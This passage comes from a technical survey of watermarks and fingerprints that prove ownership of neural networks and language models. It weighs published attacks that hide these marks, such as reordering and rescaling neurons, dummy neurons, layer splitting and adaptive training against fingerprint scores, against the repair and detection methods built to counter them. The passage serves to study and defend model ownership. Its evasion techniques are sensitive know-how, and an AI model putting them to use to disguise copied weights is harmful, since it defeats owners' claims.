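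Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, used these equivalences to attack nine published schemes, including Uchida and colleagues' scheme, DeepSigns, RIGA and two that use passports. Their attack reorders the neurons in selected layers, rescales randomly chosen neurons and flips the signs of some weights. ReLU alone does not permit sign flips, but many networks have a normalisation layer before the ReLU, which adjusts each neuron's values and multiplies them by a learned factor. If the adversary flips the signs of a neuron's incoming weights and its learned factor, and adjusts the layer's stored average to match, the changes cancel. Sign flips are especially damaging to schemes that store their message in the signs of those factors.

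The attack left the messages almost random in all nine schemes. The adversary needed no data or training, and did not have to know which scheme the owner had used or even whether there was a watermark. Yan and colleagues' 2022 paper also proves that the rewriting does not change the model's function.

A verifier could respond by putting the neurons back in order. In 2023, Yan and colleagues made that harder by also adding dummy neurons, which leave the output unchanged. The simplest kind has outgoing weights of zero, like adding 0·ReLU(7x) to the example, but a verifier can easily spot those zeros. A less obvious kind is added in groups that cancel out, such as 4·ReLU(2x) − 4·ReLU(2x). The third kind is made by splitting an existing neuron, as in the last row of the table. The adversary then rescales and shuffles all the neurons so the added ones don't stand out by size or position.

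Most of the nine schemes could not be run on the enlarged networks because the layer no longer fitted the secret matrix. The team therefore gave the verifier a repair step that deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size. Even then, adding fewer than 5% dummy neurons pushed the errors past the limit in most cases. In one test on DeepIPR, the message "this is my signature" turned into gibberish, with 51.25% of its bits wrong, while the model's accuracy stayed at 67.94%. One scheme, which hides a QR code in the pattern of weights that pruning has removed, kept its message once the repair step had restored the layer's size.

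Developers choose layer sizes freely, so a layer of the wrong size does not show where a model came from. The verifier learns only that the standard procedure won't work.

*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Kumari and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if the verifier tries to undo the changes. It distinguishes a passive verifier, who follows the scheme's procedure and stops if it fails, from an active one, who inspects the whole model for signs of tampering. Against a passive verifier, the adversary can replace a layer with two. If A is the layer's weight matrix, the adversary picks a random matrix H and a matrix G such that H·G is the identity matrix. The first new layer gets the weights A·H and the second gets G. Together they compute what A did, because multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing, but neither contains A. H can also be wider than A, so that the sizes don't match either.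 For filters, the adversary adds a border of zeros.

An active verifier could multiply the two new layers to get A back, or strip off the zeros. The advanced version of the attack therefore merges G into the next layer of the original network and fills the borders of the filters with noise. This rewriting no longer preserves the network's function, because merging the layers skips any ReLU between them and the noise affects the output. To limit the damage to the network's output, the attack first looks for the layers likely to carry a watermark. It analyses the weights as a signal made up of frequencies, and the frequency values fluctuated less in marked filter layers than in unmarked ones. Uchida and colleagues had reported that a random X left the distribution of weights looking normal, but warned that better detection methods might appear.

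Pegoraro and colleagues report that their attack, tested on small image classifiers, made detection no better than random guessing across several schemes and lowered the classifiers' accuracy by at most 4%.

| Attack | What the adversary changes | Knowledge of the scheme | Data and training | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, 2022 | Order, scale and signs | None | None | None |
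| Yan and colleagues, 2023 | Number of neurons, then their order and scale | None | None | None |
| DeepEclipse, basic | Splits layers and pads filters | None | None | None |
| DeepEclipse, advanced | Merges layers and adds noise | None | None | Up to 4% of accuracy |

These attacks undercut the common argument that anyone able to remove a watermark could have trained a model of their own. Someone with a copied file and an ordinary computer could carry out the first two. But the attacks mostly hide the message rather than destroy it. In the first three rows of the table, the network still does exactly the same computation, and a verifier who could restore its original layout would find the message there.

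### Restoring the layout before reading

Reordering was a known problem before 2022. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) proposed generating inputs that make each neuron respond in a recognisable pattern. The verifier runs these inputs through the suspect model, identifies the neurons by their responses and puts them back in order. The paper reports that this works against reordering, but a verifier also has to deal with rescaled and added neurons.

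Yan and colleagues tried to defeat their own dummy neurons. A cancelling group or a split neuron gives itself away because its members have proportional incoming weights, at least in the first layer the adversary altered. Their procedure goes through the network from front to back, merges proportional neurons by adding up their outgoing weights, and deletes any whose outgoing weights then come to zero. (It would wrongly merge the two neurons in the example above into 11·ReLU(x), because with only one input any two positive incoming weights are proportional. With hundreds of inputs this is very unlikely to happen by accident.)

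The procedure removed all the dummy neurons, but the messages were still unreadable, with scaled error rates between 51.79% and 62.37%, because the verifier did not know how the adversary had rescaled the neurons. The verifier could recover the right order and scale only by comparing the suspect model with the owner's original, and Yan and colleagues note that watermarking protocols commonly do not give the verifier the original.

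Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, built a more thorough repair tool called Canon. It runs a set of test inputs through the suspect model and records which neurons fire on which inputs. Neurons with the same firing pattern become candidates for merging, and Canon checks whether the strengths of their responses are also proportional. If a group's combined effect is zero in every later layer that uses its output, Canon deletes the group. Otherwise, it merges the group into one neuron. Finally, it adjusts all the later layers to match. This last step is hard because modern image classifiers send a layer's output along several paths and then rejoin them, so a repair on one path has to agree with the others.

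Jiang and colleagues tested Canon on four image classifiers with the same nine schemes. Their attacks used each kind of dummy neuron alone and in random sequences, combined with reordering and rescaling. They report 100% recovery with no loss of accuracy, usually within about ten seconds. Canon also didn't change the structure of untouched models, which matters because a verifier may not know whether anyone has tampered with a model.

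The 100% figure means that after the repair, every neuron in the marked layers matched a neuron in the owner's copy, allowing for changes of order and scale. When Jiang and colleagues tried to read the message directly from the repaired model, though, the share of correct bits stayed close to chance for most schemes. On a ResNet-18 classifier with the simplest dummy neurons, the share for Uchida and colleagues' scheme rose only from 57.0% before the repair to 57.8% after it. *RIGA* was the exception, rising from 45.3% to 97.7%. When the adversary added the same dummy neurons without explicit reordering or rescaling, the repair restored Uchida and colleagues' message completely. So Canon can remove the dummy neurons without the owner's copy, but in most schemes the verifier still needs that copy to read the message, much as Yan and colleagues had found.

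Canon also does not carry its repairs through attention or through the kind of normalisation that language models use, and the experiments covered only image classifiers. All the attacks in the experiments preserved the network's function exactly. If an adversary split neurons and then fine-tuned the network, the copies would drift apart, and Canon might no longer recognise them as proportional.

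One of the attacks is "adaptive" in Jiang and colleagues' description, but it adapts to the network's structure and was not built to fool Canon's test for proportional neurons. Someone could build such an attack. For any two numbers a and b,

ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) − ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) = 0

since ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) is just a, and the whole expression reduces to a + b − (a + b). An adversary could therefore add six neurons that always cancel out, even though no two of them are proportional. Canon's published steps would leave them in place. A verifier who knew about this trick could write a check for it, and the adversary could then look for another identity. With the owner's copy to hand, the verifier might do better to start at the first layer, whose inputs are in a fixed order, and search for the owner's neurons directly.

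NeuralMark's filter doesn't solve this problem either. It selects weights by position, so reordering the neurons would presumably move the marked weights out of the selected places. NeuralMark defends against overwriting, but it would still need something like Canon, plus the owner's copy, to handle rewriting.

### Marks in quantities that rewriting leaves alone

Another response is to put the message in something that the rewriting cannot change. *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer's attention mechanism uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, which affect the output through their product. An adversary can multiply one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse, which scrambles both but leaves the product the same.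 Quantities like this product are called invariants.

The owner computes an invariant from the attention weights and selected rows of the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. The owner then alters the rows at about fifty other places in the table so that, after a secret shuffling of their entries, multiplying them by the invariant gives nearly zero. The owner finds these alterations by solving linear equations, without retraining the model. To test a suspect model, the verifier repeats the multiplication with the secret shuffling and with many random ones. If the secret shuffling gives results unusually close to zero in enough places, the watermark is present. The same technique can give each customer a different mark.

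Guo and colleagues tested the scheme on three language models with about two to eight billion parameters. They report that it resists fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, reordering, rescaling, multiplication by invertible matrices, and customers who pool their copies. That range is much broader than Canon's, and the tests used the kind of model that owners now most want to protect.

But the watermark is not fully invariant, because reordering the columns of the embedding table disrupts the multiplication. The verifier first has to restore the order by comparing the suspect model's embeddings with the owner's originals, so this scheme, like Canon, requires the verifier to have the original weights. Those weights must also stay secret, as in Christ and colleagues' scheme, because an adversary who had them could find the altered rows and put the old ones back. The three models in the experiments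 (Gemma, Phi-3 and Llama 3) don't meet this condition, since anyone can download their unmarked weights.

Guo and colleagues assume the adversary knows something about how the scheme works. The pooled-copies test comes closest to attacking the mark itself, because the customers compare their models to find the altered rows. Most of the other tests are standard modifications. In a harder test, the adversary would make small changes throughout the embedding table until no shuffling came closer to zero than any other, and then measure how much accuracy the model lost.

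### When the owner's copy does most of the work

Requiring the owner's original weights is not very demanding, since the owner normally has them and can show them to a trusted verifier. But if the verifier can match every neuron in a layer of the suspect model with one in the owner's, as Canon did, that match is already strong evidence that one model came from the other, because two networks trained separately would not agree to that extent. The match works as a fingerprint, which the owner could have obtained without planting a watermark.

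A watermark can still help show which model came first. A dishonest claimant could copy someone else's published model, reorder its neurons and call the result the original, and the two models would match perfectly. A message that the owner registered before the suspect model appeared would be much harder to fake.

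## Fingerprints computed from the weights

A verifier who can read two models' weights can look for copying without any planted message. Many sets of weights do the same job about equally well, so models trained separately from different random starting weights end up with very different weights even when they behave alike. But a fine-tuned model starts from its source's finished weights, and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little.

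In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) trained eight small language models on the same short stories from different random starting points. Their fingerprint gives a score of 1 when a model is compared with itself. No pair of independently trained models in the test scored above 0.004, while fine-tuned, quantised and pruned copies all scored at least 0.855.

The simplest fingerprint is the cosine similarity of the raw weights. The verifier treats each model's weights as one long vector, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Identical models score 1, and unrelated models score close to 0 because the positive and negative products cancel out. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with models derived from it. The score was 0.998 for a version fine-tuned on 5 million tokens, 0.93 for one trained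 on 13 billion more tokens, and 0.51 for Llemma, which was trained on 700 billion more. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.03. Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the weights, which is a better clue to shared origin than the distance between them. Measured by distance, Llemma was further from Llama 2 than unrelated models were.

But reordering neurons defeats this test, just as it defeats a test of distance. When Tang and colleagues reordered all the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that allow it, the model's similarity to the original fell to 0.04. More robust fingerprints use quantities that such changes do not affect.

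### How a fingerprint survives a rotation

As in Guo and colleagues' watermark, one such quantity is the product of the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K. If x_i is the list of numbers that represents token i, the score that decides how much token i draws on token j is, apart from a constant,

score(i, j) = x_i · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · x_jᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. Suppose the adversary multiplies both matrices by the same rotation R. The product becomes W_Q·R·Rᵀ·W_Kᵀ, and since R·Rᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation, the two rotations cancel.

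For example, let each token be represented by two numbers. Let W_Q be the identity matrix I, W_K be diag(2, 1) (2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and R be a 90-degree rotation. The table lists each matrix row by row.

| | W_Q | W_K | W_Q·W_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |
| After the rotation | (0, −1), (1, 0) | (0, −2), (1, 0) | (2, 0), (0, 1) |

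The old and new W_Q have a cosine similarity of exactly 0, as do the old and new W_K. A verifier comparing raw weights would mistake the copy for an unrelated model, but the product is still diag(2, 1).

The way most current language models encode a token's position limits which rotations an adversary can use. These models group the numbers in the token's query and key into pairs and turn each pair through an angle that grows with the position, at a different rate for each pair. These turns happen between W_Q and W_Kᵀ in the formula, so the adversary's rotation cancels only if applying it before the turns gives the same result as applying it after them. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this condition holds if the adversary rotates each pair separately. The 90-degree rotation above is allowed because it stays within one pair. A rotation that mixed numbers from different pairs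 would generally change the scores and damage the model.

### Comparing the weights themselves

*HuRef* (2024) was an early fingerprint built on such products. It takes the embeddings E of a fixed list of tokens and computes terms such as E·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·Eᵀ, a table with one number for each pair of tokens. Reordering the model's internal coordinates leaves this table unchanged, because the resulting changes to E and the attention matrices cancel. Since the token order is also known, the verifier can compare two models' tables entry by entry.

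HuRef is weak against long further training. Tang and colleagues used it to compare Llemma with Llama 2 and got a similarity of 0.016, no higher than for an unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the attention fingerprint AttnDiff, got 0.51 for the same two models with what should be the same method. The published descriptions don't explain the difference. Both papers use HuRef as a baseline to beat, and a score that varies this much between research groups would be hard to rely on in court.

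*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostSpec, which summarises each product of attention matrices by its singular values. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input along its main directions, and for diag(2, 1) they are 2 and 1. If the adversary swaps the two input coordinates, the product becomes diag(1, 2), which has the same singular values, so the verifier doesn't need to undo the swap. GhostSpec uses the largest singular values of W_Q·W_Kᵀ and of a similar product of the other two attention matrices. The paper cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning mostly changes directions with small singular values. GhostSpec also aligns the two models' layers, so it can compare them even if the copy has extra or missing layers. *SELF* also uses singular values, along with eigenvalues, of matrices built from the attention weights.

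Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches but not in which directions, so quite different matrices can have similar singular values. Wang and colleagues tested 55 pairs of models, with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B as the main sources. In the layer-by-layer version of GhostSpec, rescaled and reordered copies of Llama 2 scored 0.976, and versions cut down to 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters scored about 0.9. Of two unrelated models, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0 and OPT-6.7B scored 0.50.

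AWM keeps the directions and undoes the disguise in two steps. The verifier first compares the columns of the two models' embedding tables, using only the tokens that both vocabularies share. A matching algorithm pairs the columns to maximize their total similarity, which recovers any reordering and sign flips. The verifier then applies the same reordering and signs to the query and key matrices, compares them layer by layer with a measure that ignores rotations, and averages the results. The test takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

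Zeng and colleagues tested AWM on 60 related pairs of models, ten for each of six kinds of modification: fine-tuning, long further training, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and "upcycling" (turning a model into a larger one made of several specialist parts). They also tested it on 90 unrelated pairs, formed by pairing ten 7-billion-parameter models with each other and doing the same with ten 13-billion-parameter models. The unrelated pairs had an average similarity of 0.49% among the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.26% among the 13-billion-parameter models, with a maximum of 1.5%. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef identified 52 of the 60 related pairs. A simpler fingerprint based on the spread of the attention weights, which had set off a dispute over Huawei's Pangu model, identified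 45.

The paper describes AWM's risk of false positives as "near-zero", but 90 pairs are too few to establish that. Even if the pairs were fully independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and these pairs came from only 20 models. Most related pairs scored well above 50% similarity, but the lowest, a 1-billion-parameter model pruned from Llama 3, was only 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average, which works out to roughly 4%. A verifier would have to set the cut-off between 1.5% and 4%.

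AWM's list of possible disguises may be incomplete too. An adversary could multiply one pair of coordinates in W_Q by 8 and divide the same pair in W_K by 8, which would leave every attention score unchanged unless the model normalises queries and keys separately. If the adversary used different factors for different pairs, the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ would stay the same, and so would HuRef's and GhostSpec's terms. AWM's score would fall, because AWM compares the two matrices separately with a measure that ignores uniform scaling but not uneven scaling. Zeng and colleagues tested only uniform scaling. To escape, the adversary would have to bring the score down from nearly 100% to a few per cent, and the verifier could respond by comparing the products instead.

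### Removing what all trained models share

Thakur and Khoury use another part of the network, the block of neurons that computes part of the correction each layer of a modern language model adds to its input. A matrix W_in leads into these neurons and a matrix W_out leads out. The product M = W_out·W_in stays the same if the adversary reorders or rescales the neurons.

Two unrelated models can still have slightly similar products, because training tends to give M a component proportional to the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that component:

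R = M − (tr M / d)·I

Here tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries and d is its number of rows. For M = diag(2, 1), the subtraction leaves diag(0.5, −0.5). The verifier computes R for each layer of both models, finds the best matching of layers, and averages the cosine similarities. In tests on small language models, the subtraction reduced the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

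On public models derived from Llama 2 7B, the method gave scores of 0.995 for the chat version, 0.996 for Vicuna and 0.336 for CodeLlama, which had been trained much further. Seven independently trained models with the same layer sizes all scored 0.0004 or less. Shuffling the neurons changed the scores by less than one part in ten million.

The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is large, but the test's formal statistical guarantee is weak. The test classifies a suspect model as related if it scores higher than every independent model used for calibration. With seven calibration models and no assumptions about how scores are distributed, an eighth independent model has a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. More calibration models would lower that chance, but few developers train a large model from scratch with exactly the same dimensions as someone else's. The method also can't compare models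 of different depth or width, so it can't test a copy from which an adversary has pruned whole layers.

### Comparing what happens inside the model

The other main approach is to run both models on the same inputs, called probes, and compare their internal states. This still requires white-box access to the suspect model, but the two models can have different shapes.

*REEF* (2025) feeds 200 questions to both models and records each model's internal state at the last token. For each model, it makes a table of how similar the states are for every pair of questions. It then compares the two tables rather than the states themselves, which may differ in length and order between models. The comparison uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is essentially the cosine similarity of the two tables after subtracting their averages. Reordering or rotating a model's internal coordinates doesn't change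 its table.

Tang and colleagues found two problems with this. First, the standard CKA formula is biased when there are few probes and long states. With 200 probes and 8,192 numbers per state, two sets of completely random numbers scored 0.976. Random lists of that length are almost perpendicular to one another, so both tables have large values on the diagonal and little elsewhere, which makes them look alike. A corrected formula that ignores the diagonal lowered the score to 0.001. (AWM uses the corrected formula on weights, and its margins would be about twenty times smaller without it.)

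The second problem remained after the correction. Seven unrelated pretrained models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 with one another. When the team reset the same models to random weights, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from training on similar text. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B even scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5 7B than with its own instruction-tuned version. In AWM's tests, the similarity between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independent model, was also high by REEF's measure, at about 95%, but below 1% by AWM's.

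AttnDiff uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism), it subtracts one prompt's attention pattern from the other's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It repeats this for 60 pairs, then compares the models with CKA. The subtraction helps a great deal after long further training. For example, Llemma's similarity to Llama 2 was 0.29 on the plain attention patterns and 0.99 on the differences. *FNF* (2026), as Tang and colleagues describe it, finds groups of neurons that become active together and compares how their activity varies over the same inputs.

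To capture how the internal state changes from layer to layer, Tang and colleagues' TrFP records three numbers for each layer and probe. If h_l is the state on entering layer l, counting from 0, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, these are:

- ρ_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖, the size of the layer's change relative to its input
- δ_l = ρ_l − ρ_(l−1), the difference from the previous layer (set to 0 for the first layer)
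- e_l = ‖h_(l+1) − h_0‖, the total distance from the starting state

All three numbers depend only on lengths, which don't change when the coordinates are reordered. TrFP then subtracts each layer's average over the probes, to capture how the model treats one input differently from another, and puts the three numbers on a common scale. The final score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' results, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as evidence of copying.

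Tang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both compared their own fingerprint with others. The table converts their published rates into numbers of pairs.

| Fingerprint | Tested by | Cut-off | Related pairs missed | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Tang and colleagues | 0.5 | 6 of 98 | 0 of 672 |
| HuRef | Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 | 5 of 36 | 2 of 33 |
| REEF | Tang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 of 98 | 672 of 672 |
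| REEF | Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 | 8 of 36 | 0 of 33 |
| AttnDiff | Tang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 of 98 | 480 of 672 |
| AttnDiff | Zhang and colleagues | 0.25 | 0 of 36 | 8 of 33 |
| TrFP | Tang and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 of 98 | 0 of 672 |

REEF flagged every unrelated pair of models in one study and none in the other. The two teams tested different models and implemented REEF differently. Tang and colleagues used layer 18, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over all layers. Their results differed even though they followed the same general method, so one team can't simply reuse a cut-off that works for another.

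The fixed cut-off of 0.5 also puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage. In Tang and colleagues' test, its related pairs averaged 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a higher cut-off would have avoided many of the 480 false alarms. Zhang and colleagues claim scores below 0.22 for unrelated models, but eight of the 33 in their own larger test reached 0.25. TrFP's clean result is the best in the table, but its designers picked the models, and the 672 pairs came from only seven model families.

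### Adversaries who train against the fingerprint

Most of these tests cover ordinary modifications and simple disguises. An adaptive attack is easiest when the fingerprint has no secret. Anyone with a copy of the original model can compute the scores of AWM, GhostSpec or Thakur and Khoury's method and keep changing the weights until the score is low enough.

Thakur and Khoury tried this on a small network with 24 layers, each 64 numbers wide, by searching for a change to the weights that lowered the similarity score while keeping the outputs close to the original's. An independent model scored 0.084 on this network. The attack lowered the copy's score to 0.083 with a 1.5% increase in its error measure, or to 0.054 with a 12% increase.

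The adversary could therefore make the copy look like an independent model with a 1.5% loss, which many papers would count as a successful removal. The result may not carry over to large language models. Independent models with Llama 2's dimensions scored 0.0004 or less, so an adversary would have to push the score much lower to make a copy look independent, and Thakur and Khoury did not measure how large a loss that would cause.

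The other two fingerprints tested against adaptive attacks rely on secret probes. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 12 to 48 prompt pairs from a pool of 60, and 96 training steps to suppress the attention differences on a model derived from Gemma 2. When 12 pairs leaked, the similarity on those pairs fell from 0.992 to 0.738. On another 60 pairs that the attacker had not seen, it stayed at 0.988 or above however many pairs had leaked. The attack was rather mild, because it reduced the size of the attention differences instead of targeting the similarity score.

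Tang and colleagues' attack did target the score. Lacking the owner's private probes, their adversary makes a substitute set and trains the stolen model on

total loss = L_task + λ·L_evade

where L_task measures how badly the model predicts text, L_evade is the copy's TrFP similarity to the original on the substitute probes, and λ sets how hard the adversary tries to evade the test. The experiment used two models, Falcon3 7B and Qwen3 1.7B. The adversary's probes were 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the owner's were 200 sentences from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups. The adversary trained with LoRA, which adjusts a model through small added matrices, for 1,000 steps on a public instruction-following dataset. The team tried λ at 0, 1, 5 and 10 and measured both similarities and the model's performance every 100 steps.

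The similarity quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the adversary's own probes, but it stayed above the 0.5 cut-off on the owner's private probes for both models and every λ. For Falcon3, raising λ from 5 to 10 hardly lowered the similarity on the private probes any further but made the model's performance much worse.

So in this experiment the protection depended entirely on keeping the probes secret. An adversary who had the owner's 200 probes could presumably have driven their score towards −1 as well, and the verifier would then have found no sign of copying. But a leak is much easier to recover from than with a watermark, because the owner can choose new probes after the theft and run the original model on them. Zhang and colleagues' result with fresh prompt pairs supports this approach, at least for a weak attack.

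The TrFP experiment doesn't show how the fingerprint would fare against a better-prepared adversary. Training repeatedly on the same 200 questions makes it easy for the model to learn only those questions and nothing more general. An adversary could instead use thousands of new probes from many kinds of text, and could include ToxiGen, which is public. Tang and colleagues also limited the attack to LoRA and 1,000 steps, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks need study.

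An adversary might be able to evade TrFP without any training. TrFP matches the layers of two models by relative depth, so it compares a layer halfway through one with a layer halfway through the other. A layer whose outgoing weights are all zero passes its input on unchanged. If an adversary added 32 such layers to the end of a 32-layer model, TrFP would compare the second half of the original with layers that do nothing. A verifier could easily find and delete these layers, but the adversary could then try to disguise them, much as attackers disguise dummy neurons. Tang and colleagues did not test TrFP against added layers.

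### Models trained on another model's outputs

Several of these papers report that their fingerprints survive distillation, but distillation can mean two things. In one, the developer trains an existing model further on the outputs of a second model, the teacher, and the result keeps most of the first model's weights. In the other, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model only on the teacher's outputs.

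AttnDiff's main distillation test covers only the first situation, because it compares each of its four models with the model that supplied the weights. One of the four, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, started as Qwen2.5 14B and learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5 and got a similarity of 0.9875, but the cosine similarity of the two models' raw weights was also 0.987. The comparison was therefore a test of fine-tuning and didn't examine whether the fingerprint would link the model to its teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

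Another table in the same paper seems to show a link between a model and its teacher. FuseLLM-7B started from the weights of Llama 2 7B and learned from the output probabilities of several models, including MPT-7B. The paper reports AttnDiff similarities of 0.996 between FuseLLM and Llama 2 and 0.785 between FuseLLM and MPT, compared with 0.219 between Llama 2 and MPT elsewhere in the paper.

These three numbers can't all come from the same probes. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so FuseLLM is about 5 degrees from Llama 2, and Llama 2 is about 77 degrees from MPT. FuseLLM must then be at least 72 degrees from MPT, so their similarity is at most 0.30. Either the settings differed between the tables or one of the numbers is wrong, so the result is poor evidence that AttnDiff can detect a teacher.

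Thakur and Khoury tested the second situation with students that started from fresh weights and learned partly from their teachers' outputs. The students scored 0.002 on average, about the same as the 0.003 for independent models. They imitated their teachers only slightly better than independent models did, agreeing with them on the most likely next token 1.4 percentage points more often. But even if they had imitated their teachers much better, there would be no reason to expect their weights to match.

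This is the right result for a fingerprint meant to detect copied weights, but it is of little use to an owner who objects to a rival training on its model's outputs. That owner needs evidence from the behaviour of the rival's model.

### When the verifier can't see inside

All the fingerprints in this section require white-box access to the suspect model, either to read its weights or to record its internal states. The verifier doesn't need the same access to the owner's model. A TrFP fingerprint takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, even for a model with a trillion parameters, so the owner could deposit it and the probes with a trusted party and keep the model private.

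Some online services show the probability of each possible next token, and Zhang and colleagues tried a version of AttnDiff that uses only these probabilities. A model related to Gemma 2 scored 0.82 and an unrelated one scored 0.58. They tested only those two suspect models, and they have not reproduced the scores because the original code is no longer available. The method needs probabilities for the entire vocabulary, so it can't be used with services that return only text or probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

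## Secret queries that test a model through its interface

If an adversary runs a copied model behind an online service that returns only text, the verifier has to test it with secret queries. The owner can create a watermark by training the model to give chosen answers to these queries, or find a fingerprint by searching the finished model for inputs that already produce unusual answers.

### Answers the owner plants

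Planted queries are adapted from backdoor attacks, in which someone slips altered examples into a model's training data so that it misbehaves on certain inputs and works normally on the rest. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of backdoors to prove ownership to three papers from 2018. In one of them, Adi and colleagues trained image classifiers to give randomly chosen labels to 100 abstract pictures. An abstract picture has no right label, so learning to call it "cat" hardly affects how the classifier labels other images. If there are ten possible labels, an unrelated classifier matches each random label with a probability of one in ten, and the chance that it matches at least half of the 100 is below one in 10²².

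The hedgehog scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, also trains a language model to give a planted answer, in this case to scrambled strings. No user would type such strings, so the planted answer rarely turns up by accident, but anyone watching the traffic can spot them. Questions in ordinary language are harder to spot. Chain & Hash, which Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) designed partly to make false ownership claims harder, pairs unusual questions with random words as answers. To give a random answer to a sensible question, the model has to unlearn the sensible answer, which damages it more than memorising nonsense does.

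Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore plant answers that are unlikely but still make sense, using a method they call Perinucleus sampling. The owner ranks the possible next tokens from most to least probable, skips tokens from the top until their probabilities add up to 80%, and picks one of the next three at random. For example, a model would normally reply "German" when asked for the official language of Germany, but the owner might train it to reply "Deutsch". Before training, the chosen answers had an average probability of 1.4%.

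The random pick also limits false positives. If the owner chooses among k tokens and keeps the choice secret, an unrelated model gives the chosen one with a probability of at most 1/k. Suppose the verifier sends M queries and declares a match when more than m answers are right. Then

probability of a false positive ≤ exp[−(2/M)·(m − M/k)²]

With k = 3, 100 queries and a threshold of 60, the bound is below one in a million.

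To limit the damage, the owner pulls the weights partway back towards those of the original model after each training step and mixes in ordinary text generated by the original model. The table shows the results of planting 1,024 queries in Llama 3.1 8B, with and without these safeguards, and then fine-tuning the model on a public set of instructions. The score is an average over six standard benchmarks.

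| Queries and answers | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Answers that survived fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English sentences, random answers | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| English sentences, random answers | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Perinucleus | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Perinucleus | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards improved the model's performance but made it worse at recalling the planted answers, whichever kind of answer was used. Perinucleus answers did much better in both respects, and the team could plant 24,576 of them without a significant loss of accuracy.

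A host can disturb planted answers without meaning to. Many services add a fixed instruction before each user's input, and in Nasery, Hayase and colleagues' tests this lowered the share of planted answers the model gave from 99.2% to 55.1%. Training the model with a variety of such instructions raised it to 98.5%. Merging the model with another is harder to prepare for. When the team averaged the marked model equally with Meta's instruction-tuned version, the merged model gave only 61% of the planted answers.

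MergePrint is designed for models that may be merged with others. According to Nasery and colleagues' paper on adversarial robustness, the owner first searches for inputs whose answers are likely to persist after a merge, then trains the model to give those answers. The search produces strings of unrelated tokens, so the queries look odd, like those of the hedgehog scheme.

### Answers the model already gives

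Found queries were first developed for classifiers. A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label. Two good classifiers agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, but the boundaries between their regions lie in slightly different places. IPGuard, which Cao, Jia and Gong published in 2021, searches for inputs close to the boundaries of the owner's model and counts how many a suspect model labels the same way.

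Suppose some classifiers answer "dog" when a single number is above a threshold and "cat" otherwise. The threshold is 0.50 in the owner's model, 0.51 in the copy after fine-tuning, and 0.43 and 0.58 in two independent models.

| Query | Owner's model (0.50) | Fine-tuned copy (0.51) | Independent model (0.43) | Independent model (0.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| 0.47 | cat | cat | dog | cat |
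| 0.505 | dog | cat | dog | cat |
| 0.54 | dog | dog | dog | cat |

The query at 0.20 is useless because every model gives the same answer to it. The one at 0.505 is so close to the boundary that even the copy answers it differently from the owner's model. The queries at 0.47 and 0.54 work well together, since only the owner's model and its copy answer "cat" to the first and "dog" to the second. A good query is therefore further from the boundary than ordinary changes to the model will move the boundary, but not as far as the typical gap between the boundaries of independent models. An adversary who can shift the boundary by as much as that gap, for instance by retraining the model heavily, will escape the test.

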